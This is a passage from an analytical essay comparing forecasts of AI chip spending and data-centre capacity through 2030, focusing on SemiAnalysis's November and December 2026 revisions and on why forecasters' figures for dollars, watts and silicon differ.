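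Azhar and colleagues underestimated how many tokens agents would use and overestimated how many weights models would use for each token. They expected an AI agent to use 2 million tokens a day per employee by 2028. Meta's employees already averaged about 24 million a day in 2026, counting prompts, although few companies use AI that heavily. They also expected agents to run on models that use about 3 trillion weights for each token, but Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion, roughly a hundredth as many.

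The 34% figure for 2028 could still prove right. But it leaves out training, and it compares total demand with total supply, so it cannot show a shortage of one component. By 2026, memory and 3-nanometre wafers were scarce and chip rental prices were rising.

Later forecasts have changed substantially in both directions. BloombergNEF raised its 2035 figure for American data centres by 83% in seven months, as James reported. The AI Futures Project cut its figure for world AI capacity in 2030 by about 31%, from 435 GW to the 300 GW in the earlier draft of *Europe 2031*. The revisions probably differ partly because BloombergNEF's forecast changes with newly announced projects, while the AI Futures Project models how many chips manufacturers can make.

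### SemiAnalysis's revision of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2027 to 2030 spending on AI chips by about $1.6 trillion, 11 days after publishing the previous version. The public accounts are second-hand because SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to chip companies and investors, as part of a dataset that covers 22 chip designers and more than 60 buyers (SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*). The fullest account is 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026). The old figure for 2030 comes from *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

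| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Change | Growth in new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $392 billion | $392 billion | Almost none | – |
| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | −28% | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | −41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.531 trillion | $923 billion | −40% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis gave three reasons and put more weight on the first two. Leading AI developers' annualised revenue rose by less in the third quarter than in the second, so SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of their compute purchases to what their revenue could cover. Lenders and shareholders had also become more cautious, especially about projects without a hyperscaler customer. The third reason was the midterm elections, which delayed 5.8 GW of American data centres due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Democrats won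 the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or slow construction, and those states have over 40% of planned American capacity, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The expected amount of hardware fell much less than the spending. In 2030, the total area of processor silicon in AI chips is only 15% below the old forecast, and the amount of high-bandwidth memory is 12% below. The two changes are related by:

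new spending ÷ old spending = (new silicon ÷ old silicon) × (new price ÷ old price per unit of silicon)

In 2030, buyers would get 15% less silicon and pay 29% less per unit, so their spending on it would be 40% lower (0.85 × 0.71 = 0.60). Lower prices account for about two thirds of that cut on a logarithmic scale.

Falling prices also explain how compute could keep growing while spending nearly stalls. In the new forecast, silicon area grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows 21% and 5%. The price per unit of silicon would therefore fall by a third in each of those years. 456X Semi-AI attributes the lower prices to cheaper memory and smaller profit margins at Nvidia. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports, for example, that SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips by 11% but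 left the number of chips unchanged. The average price also falls because the cuts are largest for Nvidia, whose chips are expensive. The forecast of Nvidia's 2030 computing revenue was cut by 66%.

Silicon area isn't a perfect measure of compute either. SemiAnalysis also cut its 2030 forecast of power demand by about a third, and 60% of that cut came from chips drawing less power than it had expected. If those chips also run more slowly, the compute forecast would fall by more than 15%. 2028 is an exception to the general pattern, because the memory forecast for that year fell 30%, slightly more than spending.

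SemiAnalysis made a second cut in December. It lowered its forecast of new AI capacity in 2028, excluding China, from 50.5 GW to 38 GW, and spending from $758 billion to $590 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026). Spending per gigawatt barely changed, at about $15 billion, so this cut was mostly to volume. OpenAI accounts for 6 GW of the reduction, while Anthropic's figure stayed the same. The December forecast for 2027 spending is $726 billion, compared with $627 billion in November. Each figure fits the growth rates reported with it, so SemiAnalysis probably raised its 2027 forecast while cutting the one for 2028.

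How much forecasts are revised depends strongly on how far ahead they look. In an earlier post, SemiAnalysis said that its end-of-2026 forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites had moved by only about 1% in six months. Just before the elections, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) found in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction. Most of the 62.2 GW they expected across the United States in 2028 had not been started. Forecasts seem fairly stable for sites already under construction and much less stable for later ones.

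### Forecasts for 2030 side by side

Current forecasts for 2030 measure different things. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) adds up the expected capacity of individual companies. theCUBE Research's *AI Factories Face a Long Payback Period but Trillions in Upside* projects total capital spending and compares it with revenue. Where possible, the last column below converts the forecasts into rough totals for world AI capacity.

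| Forecaster | Published figure | What it measures | Method | Rough total in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 300 GW | All AI capacity, with cooling | Limits on chip supply | 300 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, November | $923 billion | Spending on AI chips in 2030 alone | Chip shipments and prices | 260 GW |
| McKinsey | about 154 GW | Demand for AI capacity, IT power | Customers' expected needs | 185–215 GW |
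| Structure Research | 150 GW | "AI-focused" data centres | Sum of company forecasts | 150 GW |
| IEA, November | At least 90 GW | AI capacity added by 2030 | Energy model | 120 GW |
| theCUBE Research | Nearly $4 trillion | Total capital spending by 2030 | Spending and revenue | 80–100 GW |
| Enverus | 25 GW | Chips made in 2030 alone, probably without cooling | Limits on chip supply | – |

The SemiAnalysis total is the least certain. The November forecast adds up to about $3.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would buy about 230 GW at $15 billion per gigawatt, on top of the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026. The total would be higher if prices fell, but December's cut would lower it. It probably also leaves out most new capacity in China, because the December report describes the matching 2028 figures as excluding China.

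SemiAnalysis's $3.5 trillion covers only the chips, so it isn't directly comparable with theCUBE Research's $4 trillion. A complete data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so 230 GW would cost $9 trillion to $12 trillion at today's prices. Forecasts with similar dollar figures can therefore imply amounts of compute that differ more than twofold.

### Where the disagreements come from

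Some of the gaps between forecasts come from different definitions. Structure Research says that AI-focused capacity will grow 66-fold, from 2.3 GW in July 2026 to about 150 GW. Colossus 2 alone had more than half that much IT power, so the 2.3 GW must leave out most of the data centres that run AI chips. The 150 GW may be based on the same narrow definition or a broader one, so the growth rate can't usefully be compared with those in other forecasts.

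Estimates of past production can differ just as much. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about 805,000 AI chips, the research firm Bernstein at 700,000, and the US government at 200,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) suggests that the government may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

Forecasters also disagree about what will limit growth. The AI Futures Project looks mainly at chips, while the IEA gives more weight to grid connections and turbines. Extending past growth forward assumes no limit. At 2.5x a year, the 1.3 billion H100e sold in 2030 would need roughly 200 to 310 GW, even if chips become 40% more efficient each year after Rubin. Making that many chips would take all the world's estimated EUV capacity that year, or more, so either growth slows before then or the EUV estimate is far too low.

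Disagreements about demand and finance are harder to settle with engineering data. In its December report, SemiAnalysis estimates that AI developers added $35 billion of annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third, and expects $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth. It describes the AI coding market as close to saturated, with falling token prices offsetting growth in use. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than capacity. Both could be right, because customers can use more tokens while paying less for each.

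Revenue matters because outside investors now have to fund much of the growth. theCUBE Research expects less than $2 trillion of AI revenue by 2030, half of the capital spending, and thinks operators and developers will need a decade or more to break even. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic than most about developers' revenue, but it based its November cut partly on what average investors believe, since they decide which projects get funded. It also says a much stronger model could reverse OpenAI's outlook. A few quarters of revenue data could therefore change the forecasts for 2029 and 2030 considerably.

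### Errors that keep recurring

Forecasters often assume that today's bottleneck will last. AI 2027, for example, nearly ruled out the wafer shortage that arrived in 2026. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that memory and processors might become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028, but within a month the firm was cutting its forecasts because of revenue and finance. Forecasts would be more useful if they showed how the result changes under several possible limits, because even specialists have struggled to predict which one comes next.

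Another common error is to count announcements as capacity. A chart on the data site Voronoi, citing Epoch AI's data, lists ten countries as operating AI clusters with the combined computing power of 79 million H100s. Chipmakers had probably sold the equivalent of only a little over 40 million H100s by the autumn of 2026, so the total almost certainly includes planned clusters.

Mixing dollars, watts and computing power causes the most confusion, especially when news reports summarise a revision. In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast by 40% in dollars for 2030, about a third in watts and 15% in silicon. Its new forecast of total silicon area from 2026 to 2030 was 17% lower than the old one, but 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元* reported that chip shipments would fall 17% between those years. In the new forecast, silicon area nearly triples between 2027 and 2029.
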